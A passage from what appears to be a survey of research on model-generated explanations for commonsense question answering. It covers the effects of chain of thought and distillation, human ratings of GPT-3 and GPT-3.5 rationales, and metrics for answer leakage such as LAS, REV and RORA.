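Kunz and colleagues also compared usefulness with human ratings. One version of GPT-2 was trained only to write explanations, and the other was also trained to judge whether a choice was correct. Three of the researchers rated explanations for 200 examples. They found valid reasoning in 28.5% of the first version's explanations and 10.7% of the second's, and judged 44.3% and 33.3% factually correct, respectively. Despite this difference, BERT performed equally well with explanations from either version.

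The second version added new information more often, but most of it was false. One question was how an archaeologist felt on seeing artifacts he knew were fake. For the answer choice "painful memories", the first version produced the sensible objection that painful memories are not a feeling. The second produced "A person who is in fear of being embarrassed is called a bad person." The researchers suggest that such a sentence could still help BERT by pointing to other possible answers, such as embarrassment. They didn't test this, but it would explain how a nonsensical explanation can be as useful to a classifier as a reasonable one.

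### Gains that need no reasoning

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, studied distillation, in which a small model trains on text from a larger one. Mistral-7B wrote explanations for the gold answers, and three smaller models learned to produce both the answer and the explanation. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-2 scored 63.1% after training on answers alone, 67.2% when the explanation came before the answer, and 70.9% when it came after. The other two models also did best with the explanation last. In that order, the model answers before it writes any explanation, so the explanation can only have helped during training.

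Wadhwa and colleagues then shuffled the words of each explanation. GPT-2 still scored 69.6% when the shuffled text came after the answer, but only 34.6% when it came before, presumably because the model then had to generate gibberish before answering. A few words linking the question to the answer were enough for the full gain. Meaningless filler before the answer also improved GPT-2's accuracy, though never as much as real explanations did, which suggests that some of the benefit of explaining first comes from extra computation.

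Accuracy can rise even without training on explanations. In *Post-Reasoning*, Sin, Bhardwaj and Poria (2026) told 13 models to answer immediately and then justify the answer. This improved accuracy over a plain request for the answer in 84.6% of 117 combinations of model and benchmark. The improvement must come from the instruction, because the justification comes after the answer, and a user can stop the model before it writes one. The benchmarks mostly covered mathematics, science and logic, so the effect on commonsense questions is uncertain. On simple arithmetic problems, the average improvement was only about 1%.

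Intermediate steps do not have to be readable either. *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models* (2026) compares two ways of training a small Qwen model on reasoning that GPT-4o-mini wrote for CommonsenseQA. The model scored 74.4% when it learned to write the reasoning out, using an average of 79 tokens per question. It scored 77.1% when it learned to compress the reasoning into six internal steps that contain no words. People cannot read these steps, and they may not amount to reasoning.

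### Chain of thought on everyday questions

The models in the early experiments were weak, and stronger ones might make better use of their own explanations. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin et al., 2024) tested this on 14 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by comparing their direct answers with their answers after step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought). Across five commonsense datasets, average accuracy was 74.8% for direct answers and 75.7% with chain of thought. In mathematics, it rose from 22.6% to 50.2%.

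On CommonsenseQA alone, chain of thought slightly lowered the models' average score, from 79.2% with direct answers to 77.9%. Four models improved, nine declined and one stayed the same. StrategyQA was an exception among the commonsense datasets, as chain of thought significantly improved the scores of 10 of the 14 models. Its questions require several facts, so breaking them into steps is more likely to help.

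Sprague and colleagues argue that chain of thought mainly helps a model carry out calculations and keep track of the results. In their tests on MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark, up to 95% of the gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the output. One of their examples of a question that needs no calculation asks where on a river a person could catch water in an upright cup on a sunny day. A model that knows something about waterfalls can often answer this at once.

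These models are now old, but newer results are similar. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), four of five small models did slightly worse with chain of thought on a task about social situations, while most improved clearly on logic. All five improved by seven to eleven points on sports questions, which can depend on recalling a fact such as which sport a player plays. Writing the fact down may help a model use it.

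On the commonsense puzzles in *BrainBench* (2026), extended thinking raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 3.3 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 3.0. GPT-5.4 gained 26.7 points on questions about what people mean or intend, but thinking lowered accuracy in several other categories. The paper suggests that thinking sometimes led the models to abandon a correct initial answer.

Training on chains of thought gives a similar split between subjects. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 18 datasets, with and without explanations written by GPT-3.5. The explanations raised accuracy by more than 40 points on each of the four mathematics datasets but lowered it on 11 of the 18 datasets overall. They tended to help most on the tasks that were hardest for the model. The researchers had kept only explanations that led to the correct answer, so serious errors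 in them are unlikely to be the main cause of the losses.

### Explanations as examples in a prompt

People also include explanations in a few solved examples in the prompt to show a model how to answer. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) compared explanations from different sources for this purpose. They gave four models (GPT-4o-mini, two Llama models and Mistral-7B) six examples each, chosen from questions that the model had got wrong. All the explanations justified the gold answer.

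The table shows average accuracy on ECQA. The last column comes from a separate test in which the researchers swapped explanations among examples so that they no longer matched the questions. It shows the change in percentage points compared with matching explanations, for examples selected by a measure of faithfulness.

| Explanations in the examples | Accuracy (%) | Change after swapping |
|---|---|---|
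| None | 79.1 | – |
| Written by the model itself | 75.3 | −6.2 |
| Written by people (ECQA) | 77.3 | +0.2 |
| Written by GPT-4o-mini | 79.9 | −12.4 |
| Written by o3-mini | 78.0 | −0.2 |

Only GPT-4o-mini's explanations did better than no explanations, and by less than a point. Dhaini and colleagues conclude from all six of their datasets that explanations often help, and the gains on some of the other datasets were large. For example, o3-mini's explanations raised accuracy on a sarcasm recognition dataset from 58.7% to 81.4%. For commonsense questions, their results agree with those for chain of thought.

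Swapping in explanations from other questions hurt performance when the explanations came from GPT-4o-mini or the models themselves, so the models were sensitive to the content of those explanations. Swapping the human-written ECQA explanations made no difference, so if these helped the models, it was not by showing why a particular answer was right.

Dhaini and colleagues also checked whether more faithful explanations are more useful. They scored the models' own explanations with two automatic measures of faithfulness and compared the highest- and lowest-scoring ones with a random selection. On ECQA, the most faithful explanations by the first measure raised accuracy by 1.2 points, while the least faithful lowered it by 15.5, almost entirely because one Llama model did very badly. By the second measure, the most faithful explanations raised accuracy by 2.2 points and the least faithful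 raised it by 4.6. The two measures gave conflicting results for roughly half of the explanations, so it is hard to say whether either one identified the faithful ones.

### From accuracy to validity

Researchers can credit a gain to the reasons in an explanation only if they rule out other causes. The explanation must not give away the answer, an unfamiliar format must not handicap the baseline model, and text of similar length without the reasons should help less. The QuaRTz experiment meets the first two conditions, but people wrote its statements. CAGE's gain was the original evidence for generated explanations, but the experiment did not control for hints at the answer or for the length of the text.

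A well-controlled gain would suggest that the explanation added something the model could use, but Kunz and colleagues' results suggest that false statements can be useful too. The gain would also show that the answer depended on the text, as causal faithfulness requires, but not that the model used the text as a reader would expect. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), for instance, accuracy on a set of commonsense items depended on the line of the chain that states the answer, not on the line of reasoning before it.

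A lack of improvement in accuracy is even weaker evidence of whether an explanation is valid. Writing down that hikers carry food in backpacks adds no information for a model that has already learned it, but the sentence is true and may well be the reason for the model's answer. Average accuracy can also stay the same while many answers change, if reasoning corrects some mistakes and introduces as many others. And where the gold answer is doubtful, as it may be for about a fifth of CommonsenseQA questions, good reasoning can lower a model's score.

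## How often are generated explanations wrong, empty or unsupportive?

A model's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its explanations are valid, so researchers have also had people rate the explanations. On CommonsenseQA, these ratings suggest that false explanations became rare as models improved, but many explanations still added little to the question and answer. The most detailed ratings cover GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which are now old.

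### Early models

Rajani and colleagues printed a random sample of CAGE's explanations, which illustrates the main faults. One question asks what feeling you can get from knitting, and the gold answer is "relaxation". The explanation generated before the answer was "knitting is the only thing that is relaxing", which supports the answer but is false. The explanation generated after the answer was "you can do knitting to get the feeling of what?", which only repeats the question. For a question about an activity that involves talking, the explanation was that people talk to each other, which is true but doesn't favor the gold answer, "confession", over "carnival" or "state park".

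Several other samples use the word "only", as in the claims that the only purpose of a bath is to clean yourself and that pickles are the only thing that can be found in a jar. The model may have learned this from CoS-E, whose workers often defended an answer as the only one that fitted. "Only" makes sense when it refers to the answer choices, but it is usually false as a claim about the world.

Samples can't show how common each fault is. In *KNOW How to Make Up Your Mind!*, Jang, Majumder and colleagues (2023) later asked people to rate whether explanations justified the answer, from 0 ("no") to 1 ("yes"). CAGE's explanations averaged 0.43, and those of WT5-base, a small version of Narang and colleagues' model, averaged 0.55.

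Sun and colleagues measured how often generated explanations add background knowledge. They trained one T5 model on CoS-E and another on ECQA, and showed raters each generated explanation beside the human-written one for the same question. Over 120 questions, 37.5% of the CoS-E model's explanations and 41.7% of the ECQA model's added background knowledge, so about six in ten added none. Training on the much richer ECQA explanations made little difference to this rate but had a larger effect on leakage. Raters judged that 64.2% of the ECQA model's explanations gave away the answer, compared with 40.8% of the CoS-E model's.

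These percentages depend on the comparison, apparently because raters judged each explanation partly by the one beside it. Raters found that ECQA's human explanations added knowledge in 85.8% of cases when shown beside CoS-E's, but in only about 63% when shown beside T5's. The figure for CoS-E's explanations rose from 30.0% beside ECQA's to about 46% beside T5's.

### GPT-3 with the gold answer supplied

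Wiegreffe and colleagues studied a summer 2021 version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and no training in following instructions. Each prompt contained 8 to 24 solved examples, each with a question, its choices, the gold answer and an explanation. The prompt ended with a new question, its gold answer and the word "why?", and GPT-3 then generated an explanation. They collected one explanation for each of 250 CommonsenseQA questions, and three people judged each explanation.

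The examples in the prompt had a large effect on the explanations. When they came from CoS-E, GPT-3 sometimes reproduced the sentence about rivers and valleys that appears with many unrelated questions in that dataset. The researchers therefore wrote 115 explanations to use as examples. Raters preferred the explanations GPT-3 generated from these to the ones it generated from CoS-E examples (79.6% to 6.9%) and from ECQA examples (74.7% to 15.9%).

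With the researchers' examples, GPT-3's explanations also compared well with human-written ones. Raters preferred them to CoS-E's in 78.9% of comparisons and preferred CoS-E's in 7.2%. Against ECQA, the result was nearly even, with 45.7% for GPT-3 and 44.5% for ECQA. When the examples came from ECQA instead, raters preferred GPT-3's explanations in 34.4% of comparisons and ECQA's in 52.7%.

However, raters can prefer an explanation that isn't good. One question asks for the result of applying for a job, and the gold answer is "being employed". GPT-3 wrote, "Applying for a job can result in being employed, which is a positive outcome." This adds only that having a job is good, but all three raters preferred it to the CoS-E explanation, "being employed applying for job", and two of the three preferred it to the one in ECQA.

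The researchers therefore also had people rate each quality separately. They coded "no" as −1 and "yes" as 1 and reported the averages, which the table converts into approximate percentages of "yes" answers.

| Question for the raters | GPT-3 | CoS-E | ECQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the explanation grammatical? | nearly 100% | 35% | 55% |
| Does it add anything to the question and answer? | 55% | 55% | 80% |
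| If so, is the new material relevant to justifying the answer? | 75% | 35% | 85% |
| Is the explanation acceptable overall? | 75% | 5% | 55% |

GPT-3's explanations were seldom false. On a scale from −1 (generally false) to 1 (generally true), they averaged 0.8, compared with 0.6 for ECQA and 0.5 for CoS-E. With an average of 0.8, at most about one in ten ratings can have been "generally false".

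Empty explanations were much more common. GPT-3 averaged 0.1 for new information, compared with 0.6 for ECQA, so raters found nothing new in almost half of cases. When the question was about the state of a person's bladder right after urinating, GPT-3 just restated the gold answer, that the bladder is empty. CoS-E scored as well as GPT-3 for new information, but only because irrelevant text also counts as new. For example, the fragment about an American horror comedy film counts as new information for the question about what Sarah thought boys had.

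When raters found something new, they considered it relevant to GPT-3's answer about 75% of the time. Together, the two averages suggest that raters found new information that also supported the answer in only around 40% of ratings. This figure is rough because the published averages don't show how the two ratings overlap.

Ratings of overall acceptability can hide differences in relevance and truthfulness. Acceptability hardly depended on whether GPT-3 had answered the question correctly on its own, but raters considered the new material relevant about 85% of the time when it had, compared with 65% when it had not. The explanations were also somewhat less truthful when GPT-3 had answered wrongly, averaging 0.7 instead of 0.9. GPT-3 evidently gave true and relevant reasons less reliably for answers it would not have chosen.

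### How far raters agree

All three raters accepted 46.3% of GPT-3's explanations, and at least two accepted 77.9%. The gap between these figures is large because the raters often disagreed. Wiegreffe and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. For GPT-3's explanations, alpha was 0.45 on relevance, 0.32 on truth and 0.28 on acceptability.

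Alpha was only 0.09 for whether an explanation added anything new. Because "yes" and "no" were almost equally common, this means two raters gave the same answer about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The finding that almost half of the explanations are empty therefore averages conflicting opinions, and another group of raters might judge quite different explanations to be empty. Alpha was also low for grammar (−0.01), but because almost everyone gave the same answer, which can make alpha low even when raters agree.

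The raters may have disagreed because the question is hard. For instance, people could reasonably disagree about whether "which is a positive outcome" counts as new information. Careless work is unlikely to be the main reason, since the raters had passed a qualifying exam and the researchers replaced the ratings of anyone who worked implausibly fast or whose removal substantially improved agreement.

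### Choosing the best of five explanations

A model whose explanation is rejected may still be able to produce a better one. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested this by sampling four more explanations for each question. These were worse on average, and all three raters accepted only 25.1% of them. But 79.5% of the questions now had at least one explanation out of five that all three raters accepted. Some of this increase may be due to luck, since the raters often disagree and more explanations give more chances for all three to accept one.

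The researchers trained a filter to find good explanations automatically. They used T0-3B, a language model with three billion parameters, and about 4,500 explanations that people had rated for acceptability. For each new question, the filter picked one of five explanations. All three raters had accepted its choice for 59.9% of the questions, compared with 30.6% for a random choice and 52.0% for the explanation to which GPT-3 gave the highest probability. A perfect filter would have reached about 80%.

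A filter that was given only the explanation still scored 47.3%. It could not check whether the explanation supported the answer, so it must have relied on features such as grammar, style or general truth. More than half of the full filter's advantage over random choice may therefore come from features unrelated to the question.

Even so, the filter made the explanations more informative. For 156 questions, it selected a different explanation from GPT-3's default. Raters found new information in about 85% of these replacements, compared with 55% of the defaults, and the new information was relevant about 95% of the time instead of 75%. The replacements were slightly less grammatical and slightly less truthful, perhaps because more information leaves more room for mistakes. Raters preferred the filtered GPT-3 explanations to ECQA's by 70.1% to 19.9%, although their agreement on these preferences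 was barely above chance.

Two of the filter's choices show its value and the difficulty of judging it. One question asks where there would be an auditorium with only one person speaking, and the gold answer is "university campus". GPT-3's most probable explanation says that auditoriums are used for lectures, but doesn't mention universities. The filter chose one that connects such lectures with campuses, and all three raters accepted it. Another question asks where a man removed a shelf to make room for tall hardcovers, and the answer is "bookcase". The filter chose an explanation saying that tall books need more vertical space, so an upper shelf has to be removed. This counted as a mistake because not all the raters accepted it. They did all accept an alternative that says something might need to be removed to make room for other things, without mentioning the shelf.

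### What raters reward

Across all the explanations they studied, Wiegreffe and colleagues found that acceptability was almost unrelated to new information, with a correlation of 0.05, compared with 0.31 for grammar and 0.22 for relevance. But the filter, which learned only from judgments of acceptability, still chose explanations with much more new information, so the low correlation may not mean that raters hardly care whether an explanation adds information.

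This may be because the researchers pooled GPT-3's explanations with those from CoS-E, ECQA and e-SNLI when they calculated the correlation. ECQA's explanations are informative but often ungrammatical, and raters, who didn't see the distractors, often thought they contained too much information. GPT-3's are well written but less informative. Pooling the explanations could hide raters' preference for the more informative ones within each source. The raters' low agreement on what counts as new information would weaken any correlation further.

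Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *ACORN*. Five people rated each of 3,500 explanations, including 500 that GPT-3.5 wrote while answering CommonsenseQA questions itself. The researchers then trained a model to predict each explanation's overall star rating from its other ratings. Ratings for new information accounted for 58% of the predictive importance, those for truth 20%, and those for good writing only 7%.

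The two studies asked different questions. The ACORN raters used a four-step scale to judge how much new information there was "to support" the answer, so irrelevant additions presumably didn't count. They also gave the star rating along with the other ratings, and a good overall impression may have influenced them all. Wiegreffe and colleagues collected acceptability ratings in a separate round. Some of the ACORN explanations were for another dataset, whose questions ask for a cause or effect.

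The table gives the average ACORN ratings for CommonsenseQA.

| Quality | GPT-3.5 | CoS-E | ECQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall (1 to 5 stars) | 3.20 | 1.89 | 3.05 |
| New information (0 = none, 1 = some, 2 = sufficient, 3 = ample) | 1.00 | 0.32 | 1.29 |
| Well written | 97% | 34% | 57% |
| Relevant to the question and answers | 100% | 77% | 100% |
| Contains unnecessary statements | 4% | 41% | 11% |
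| Shows the difference between the choices | 1% | 1% | 96% |

The average and spread of the truth ratings suggest that most raters considered about 97% of GPT-3.5's explanations factual and about 1% false. They apparently considered roughly 9% of ECQA's human-written explanations false, which fits the weak reasons its annotators sometimes gave for rejecting wrong answers. GPT-3.5 was more truthful than the human writers but claimed less, offering only "some" new information on average and almost never explaining why the other choices were worse.

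On the cause-and-effect questions, which have only two choices, 95% of GPT-3.5's explanations showed the difference between the choices, and its overall rating rose to 4.21 stars. Its explanations could still be badly wrong. When asked why a woman had woken up, it chose sleeping pills over her husband's snoring and wrote that "taking sleeping pills is a direct cause of awakening". Raters considered this explanation well written and relevant, but false, and gave it one star.

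Improving the writing alone did not lead to high ratings. When Brassard and colleagues had GPT-3.5 correct the language of CoS-E explanations without adding content, the share that raters considered well written rose from 34% to 72%, but the overall rating rose only from 1.89 to 2.06.

It is less clear what people reward when they choose between two explanations. Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, tried to predict such choices from 12 qualities, scored by three language models and, for a sample, by the researchers themselves. Correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the best predictors. They defined plausibility as whether an explanation sounds right "regardless of truth", so a preference may partly reflect how convincing an explanation is. In some analyses, being more informative counted against an explanation. Their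 data were mostly mathematics and logic questions, where a reader can often check each step, and they left commonsense questions for later work.

### Explanations that contradict each other

Contradictory explanations reveal a problem even if no one checks the facts. *Make Up Your Mind!* (Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, 2019) defines two explanations as inconsistent if they give contradictory arguments about the cases they explain. For example, a model answering two questions about the same picture might say that there is an animal because there is a dog, and that there is no husky because there is no dog. Either at least one of these explanations is unfaithful, or the model reached at least one of its answers in a faulty way.

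The contradiction alone doesn't show which is the case. The model may have detected the dog when processing the first question but missed it when processing the second. Both explanations would then be faithful, although one would be false.

Camburu and colleagues looked for contradictions in the explanations of their e-SNLI model, which judges whether one sentence follows from another. They created opposites of each explanation, for instance by deleting "not". A second model then proposed a new sentence that might lead the first model to give one of these opposites. The researchers gave the new sentence to the first model and counted a contradiction only if its explanation matched one of the opposites word for word.

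Starting from 9,824 test cases, researchers found 540 different pairs of contradictory explanations. About 18% of the proposed sentences were unrealistic, which left an estimated 443 pairs, or 4.5 per 100 test cases. For example, the model wrote that snowboarding is done outside in one case and that it is not done outside in another. The researchers found no contradictions when they searched by hand, so an ordinary user might rarely notice one.

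Jang and colleagues extended the search to CoS-E. They used ConceptNet to produce more kinds of opposites, for instance by replacing an adjective with its antonym. They kept the question and the gold answer the same and changed only the two distractors, so a contradiction meant that the model had reversed a claim because the distractors changed.

The search found contradictions for 0.42% of the commonsense questions with CAGE and 0.95% with WT5-base. On e-SNLI, the rate for WT5-base was 12.88%. The difference doesn't show that explanations of commonsense answers are more consistent, since changing two distractors is less likely to change a model's explanation than changing a whole sentence. All these rates are minimums, because the search missed any contradiction in a form that the rules did not produce.

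Jang and colleagues conclude that better-rated explanations are not necessarily more consistent, because WT5-base had both a higher rating and a higher contradiction rate than CAGE on CoS-E. This is weak evidence, since the contradiction rates correspond to about nine questions for WT5-base and four for CAGE. On e-SNLI, the better-rated of the two models they tested had fewer contradictions. Adding related facts from ConceptNet to the input reduced the contradiction rates on CoS-E to 0.84% for WT5-base and 0.11% for CAGE, and people did not rate the explanations any lower.

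### Newer models

A search found no studies from 2025 or 2026 that repeat these ratings of CommonsenseQA explanations on current models. Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner (2026) provide the closest evidence in *CommonWhy*, for which they wrote 15,000 "why" questions about real people, places and events. One question is why An Chang-ok couldn't have voted for Choi Kyu-hah to become president of South Korea. Acceptable explanations include that An was born in 2003, long after Choi took office in 1979, and that Choi did not become president through a public election. As in the GPT-3 study, the model receives the conclusion and only has to explain it.

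GPT-4o judged whether each explanation was equivalent to one on a list of accepted reasons. It marked as correct about 68% of the explanations from o3, 59% from GPT-5.1, 45% from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 41% from each of Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.2. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, and later ones may do better.

The remaining explanations are not necessarily false. Two annotators compiled the lists from facts in the Wikidata database and kept only the reasons both had found, so a model could give a good reason that was not listed. The judge can also make mistakes. In Brassard and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's ratings correlated with the majority opinion of human raters at 0.69 for truth and 0.71 for new information, and the researchers advised against completely replacing people with it.

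Toroghi and colleagues also split the explanations marked as correct into single claims and checked these against Wikidata and Wikipedia. Even these explanations often contained claims that neither source supported, especially when the question was about an obscure person. An explanation can therefore give an acceptable reason but also include invented details. Such errors are probably less common on CommonsenseQA, which tests more general knowledge and has few questions that depend on a person's date of birth or nationality.

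Other studies have counted correct answers with wrong explanations, but on different tasks. In *Pun Unintended* (2025), models had to recognize puns and explain them. Even for puns they recognized, GPT-4o, Gemini and R1 gave incorrect explanations at least 20% of the time, and weaker models did so up to 40% of the time. In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026), three models with seven or eight billion parameters gave flawed reasoning for 50% to 69% of their correct answers. The rate averaged 51% on ARC, a set of school science questions, and 68% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. These figures depend on the study's threshold for flawed reasoning, and the models were far smaller than the leading ones.

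## How can restating the question or giving away the answer be measured?

The people who rated GPT-3's explanations agreed little better than chance on whether an explanation added anything to the question and answer. Researchers have therefore tried to measure this with a second model instead of human raters. Most methods build on simulatability, which is how much an explanation helps an observer predict a model's answers. If the observer correctly predicts 60% of the answers from the questions alone and 75% when it also sees the explanations, the gain is 15 percentage points.

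An explanation can pass this test just by naming the answer. An observer who reads that a frisbee in play is likely to be in the air can predict the answer "air" by matching words, without learning why the model chose it. The explanation "The answer is air" would do at least as well. A careful account of how thrown discs move might do worse, because the observer would have to infer which choice it favors.

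Sun and colleagues found that most ECQA explanations give away the answer but also add knowledge. Penalizing every explanation that names the answer would therefore penalize many that add knowledge, so a useful measure has to assess the reasons an explanation gives separately from whether it gives away the answer.

### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained T5-base as the observer, or simulator, to predict another model's answers from the question and the explanation. During training, they randomly hid the question or the explanation so that the simulator learned to use each on its own. For every test question, the simulator then predicted the model's answer from the question alone, from the explanation alone, and from both.

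An explanation counts as leaking if the simulator can predict the model's answer from it without the question. It gains one point if adding it to the question turns a wrong prediction into a right one, loses one if it does the reverse, and otherwise scores zero. The researchers average these scores separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations. The leakage-adjusted score, LAS, is the mean of the two averages:

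LAS = ½ × (average gain of leaking explanations + average gain of non-leaking explanations)

Suppose that 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise the simulator's accuracy by 35 points, while the other 20 raise it by 5. The raw gain is 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 5 = 29 points, and the adjusted gain is (35 + 5) / 2 = 20. If 95 explanations leaked and the gains within each group stayed the same, the raw gain would rise to 33.5, but the adjusted gain would still be 20, so a model can't improve its adjusted gain just by leaking more often.

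The adjustment reduces the influence of leakage but doesn't eliminate it, because the leaking explanations still determine half the score. It also makes the score depend heavily on a few items. In the example, each non-leaking explanation counts four times as much as a leaking one. If every explanation leaks, the score is undefined.

Hase and colleagues tested human explanations and four T5-based systems on the three-choice version of CoS-E. The margins in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

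| Source of the explanations | Simulator's accuracy with question and explanation (%) | LAS (points) |
|---|---|---|
| People (CoS-E) | 90.1 | 14.7 ± 3.8 |
| Model that explains every choice, then picks one | 88.5 | 10.3 ± 3.4 |
| Model that explains, then answers (as in CAGE) | 82.2 | 3.8 ± 1.8 |
| Model that answers, then explains | 92.3 | −1.3 ± 4.0 |
| Model that answers and explains separately | 81.1 | −7.1 ± 3.6 |

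Explanations from the model that answers first made its answers the easiest to predict, but about 86% of them leaked, and the model's adjusted score was about zero. The negative score in the last row came from non-leaking explanations, which tended to mislead the simulator. These scores are rough, because when the researchers retrained everything with different random starting values, the second row ranged from 7.2 to 13.4 and the fourth from −1.3 to 6.3.

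To check the simulator, three of the researchers did the same task for 600 items from CoS-E and e-SNLI. Their leakage labels agreed moderately with the simulator's (rank correlation 0.53). But they could guess the answer from 87 of the 214 explanations that the simulator had classed as non-leaking, so many of these did leak it. The correlation for the gain from each explanation was only 0.29.

LAS also had no clear relation to crowdworkers' ratings of explanation quality. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the simulator could guess the answer from the explanation alone. People may like explanations that state the answer, but Hase and colleagues point out that good explanations also tend to give the answer away.

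Wiegreffe and colleagues use a simpler variant, which later papers call RQ (rationale quality). It measures how much the explanation helps a simulator predict the gold answer, rather than the model's own answer, and does not adjust for leakage. Both measures consider only which answer the simulator picks, so if it can already predict the answer from the question, an excellent explanation and an empty one both score zero.

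### REV and the vacuous baseline

Chen, Brahman and colleagues designed *REV* to measure smaller differences and to give vacuous explanations no credit. A model turns the question and answer into a statement, which serves as the vacuous baseline. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator", the baseline is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." An explanation gets a positive score only if it gives an evaluator more information about the answer than the baseline does.

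The evaluator consists of two T5 models, trained on gold answers and human explanations. One predicts the answer from the restatement alone, and the other from the restatement and the explanation. The score compares the probabilities they give to the answer:

REV = log₂ P(answer, given restatement and explanation) − log₂ P(answer, given restatement)

If the explanation raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.8, the score is log₂(0.8 / 0.5), or about 0.68 bits. The score is zero if the probability stays at 0.5, and −1 if it falls to 0.25. Using another base for the logarithm would change only the scale.

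The evaluator can be unsure of the answer even when the restatement contains it, because it receives neither the original question nor the choices and must identify which words of the statement are the answer. A perfect reader might always be able to do this, in which case an explanation would add no information. REV therefore measures the information that a particular kind of model can extract, known as conditional V-information, and its scores depend on which model is used as the evaluator.

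The table shows the average scores for human explanations and for those from T5-Large, an older model that the researchers trained on each dataset.

| Dataset | Human | Generated for the gold answer | Model answers, then explains | Model explains, then answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| CoS-E (version 1.11) | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

ECQA's human explanations scored far above CoS-E's, as they did in human ratings. On CoS-E, the model's explanations scored higher than the human explanations it had learned from. Chen and colleagues found that the model's explanations generally supported the answer but added little new knowledge. A high score can therefore reflect either clear support for an answer or new knowledge.

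On e-SNLI, even the human explanations averaged only 0.08. The researchers attribute this to stock phrases such as "A implies B". Another likely reason is that the baseline already uses "implies" or "contradicts" to relate the two sentences, so the explanations add little information for the evaluator.

The evidence that REV matches human judgment is mixed. For 230 ECQA questions, crowdworkers ranked the four sources of explanations in the same order as REV, whereas LAS and RQ reversed the last two. But matching the order of four averages is a lenient test. The researchers also scored the 250 GPT-3 explanations that Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues had collected. In 80% of cases, the sign of the REV score matched people's judgment of whether the explanation supported the answer. This may not be strong evidence, because a majority of raters had accepted nearly as large a share of those explanations.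 If most of them also supported the answer, a measure that was always positive might have done about as well. REV did distinguish between explanations more finely than LAS and RQ, for which 56% and 60% of the scores were zero.

Some near-restatements also get high scores. For a question about where people keep old pictures, "Attic is a place where old pictures are kept" scored 0.34. For a question about the effect of doing housework all day (answer: "get tired"), a garbled sentence about getting tired from housework scored 1.36, well above the average for ECQA's human explanations. The different wording may have helped the evaluator pick out the answer in the baseline.

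A later test supports this suspicion. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, used the question itself as the explanation and got a REV score of 0.436, higher than the REV score of any explanation type in their main comparisons. Repeating the question explains nothing, but an evaluator given both the question and its restatement can find the answer by comparing them.

### Removing the leaked part

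RORA, the measure that Jiang and colleagues propose, uses the question alone as its baseline and tries to make the evaluator ignore whatever gives away the answer. It has three steps:

1. A small, simple model learns to predict the answer from the explanation alone. Such a model can hardly follow an argument, so the words it relies on are probably giveaways.
2. A second model rewrites those words to fit each of the possible answers and leaves most of the explanation alone. For a yes-or-no question, this produces one version that points to "yes" and another that points to "no", whichever is correct.
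3. The evaluator trains on all the versions, with a penalty for relying on anything whose connection to the correct answer changes from one version to another.

The score is how much the explanation then raises the log-probability of the correct answer. The simpler method of deleting the giveaway words can still reveal the answer, because the gaps can be clues. In English, for example, a gap before a verb may show that the sentence contained "not".

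Jiang and colleagues tested the measures on three kinds of explanation with known faults. The first kind only stated the answer ("The answer is Rio de Janeiro"), the second restated the question with the answer filled in, and the third was an ECQA explanation with the answer added at the end. A good measure should score the third kind about the same as the original ECQA explanations, and the first two much lower. The table shows the results on CommonsenseQA. Each column has its own scale, so scores can only be compared within a column.

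| Explanation | RORA | REV | LAS | RQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 1.30 | 0.284 | 0.365 | 0.425 |
| ECQA with the answer added | 1.33 | 0.271 | 0.373 | 0.432 |
| CoS-E | 0.398 | 0.128 | 0.198 | 0.235 |
| Restatement | 0.325 | 0.013 | 0.425 | 0.402 |
| Answer only | 0.025 | −0.010 | 0.506 | 0.432 |

LAS fails this test badly, as the bare answer gets the highest score. RORA and REV both pass, but RORA scores the restatement nearly as high as the CoS-E explanations, while REV scores it close to zero. RORA's result could mean that it fails to remove all the leakage from restatements, or it could reflect the poor quality of the CoS-E explanations. The REV score for ECQA is much lower here than the 0.79 in the original study, probably in part because Jiang and colleagues used a smaller T5 model as the evaluator.

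RORA has a clearer advantage on the yes-or-no questions of StrategyQA. A restatement such as "Chuck Norris could ride a horse" shows that the answer is yes, so an explanation can add almost nothing to REV's baseline. On REV, the human explanations scored −0.038, below the bare answer's 0.147. On RORA, the human explanations scored 0.115 and the bare answer scored 0.038.

For the same dataset, Jiang and colleagues asked people to rate explanations from four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 7B. RORA's scores for individual explanations had a correlation of 0.36 with these ratings, compared with 0.05 for REV. That is a large improvement but still a weak match, and they didn't repeat the comparison on CommonsenseQA. RORA also ranked the four models in the same order as people did, but so did RQ, which has no protection against leakage.

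The penalty in the third step needs some tuning. If it is too weak, leakage still affects the scores, but if it is far too strong, the evaluator ignores the reasons as well and every score falls toward zero.

### When the bare answer is the best explanation

Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, tested such measures in almost the opposite way, requiring a good measure to give the bare answer the highest score. They reasoned that simulatability measures how consistent an explanation is with the model's answer, and nothing is more consistent with an answer than the answer itself. They also required that the score change when the explanation's meaning changes, and that the bare answer's score not depend on how often the model is right.

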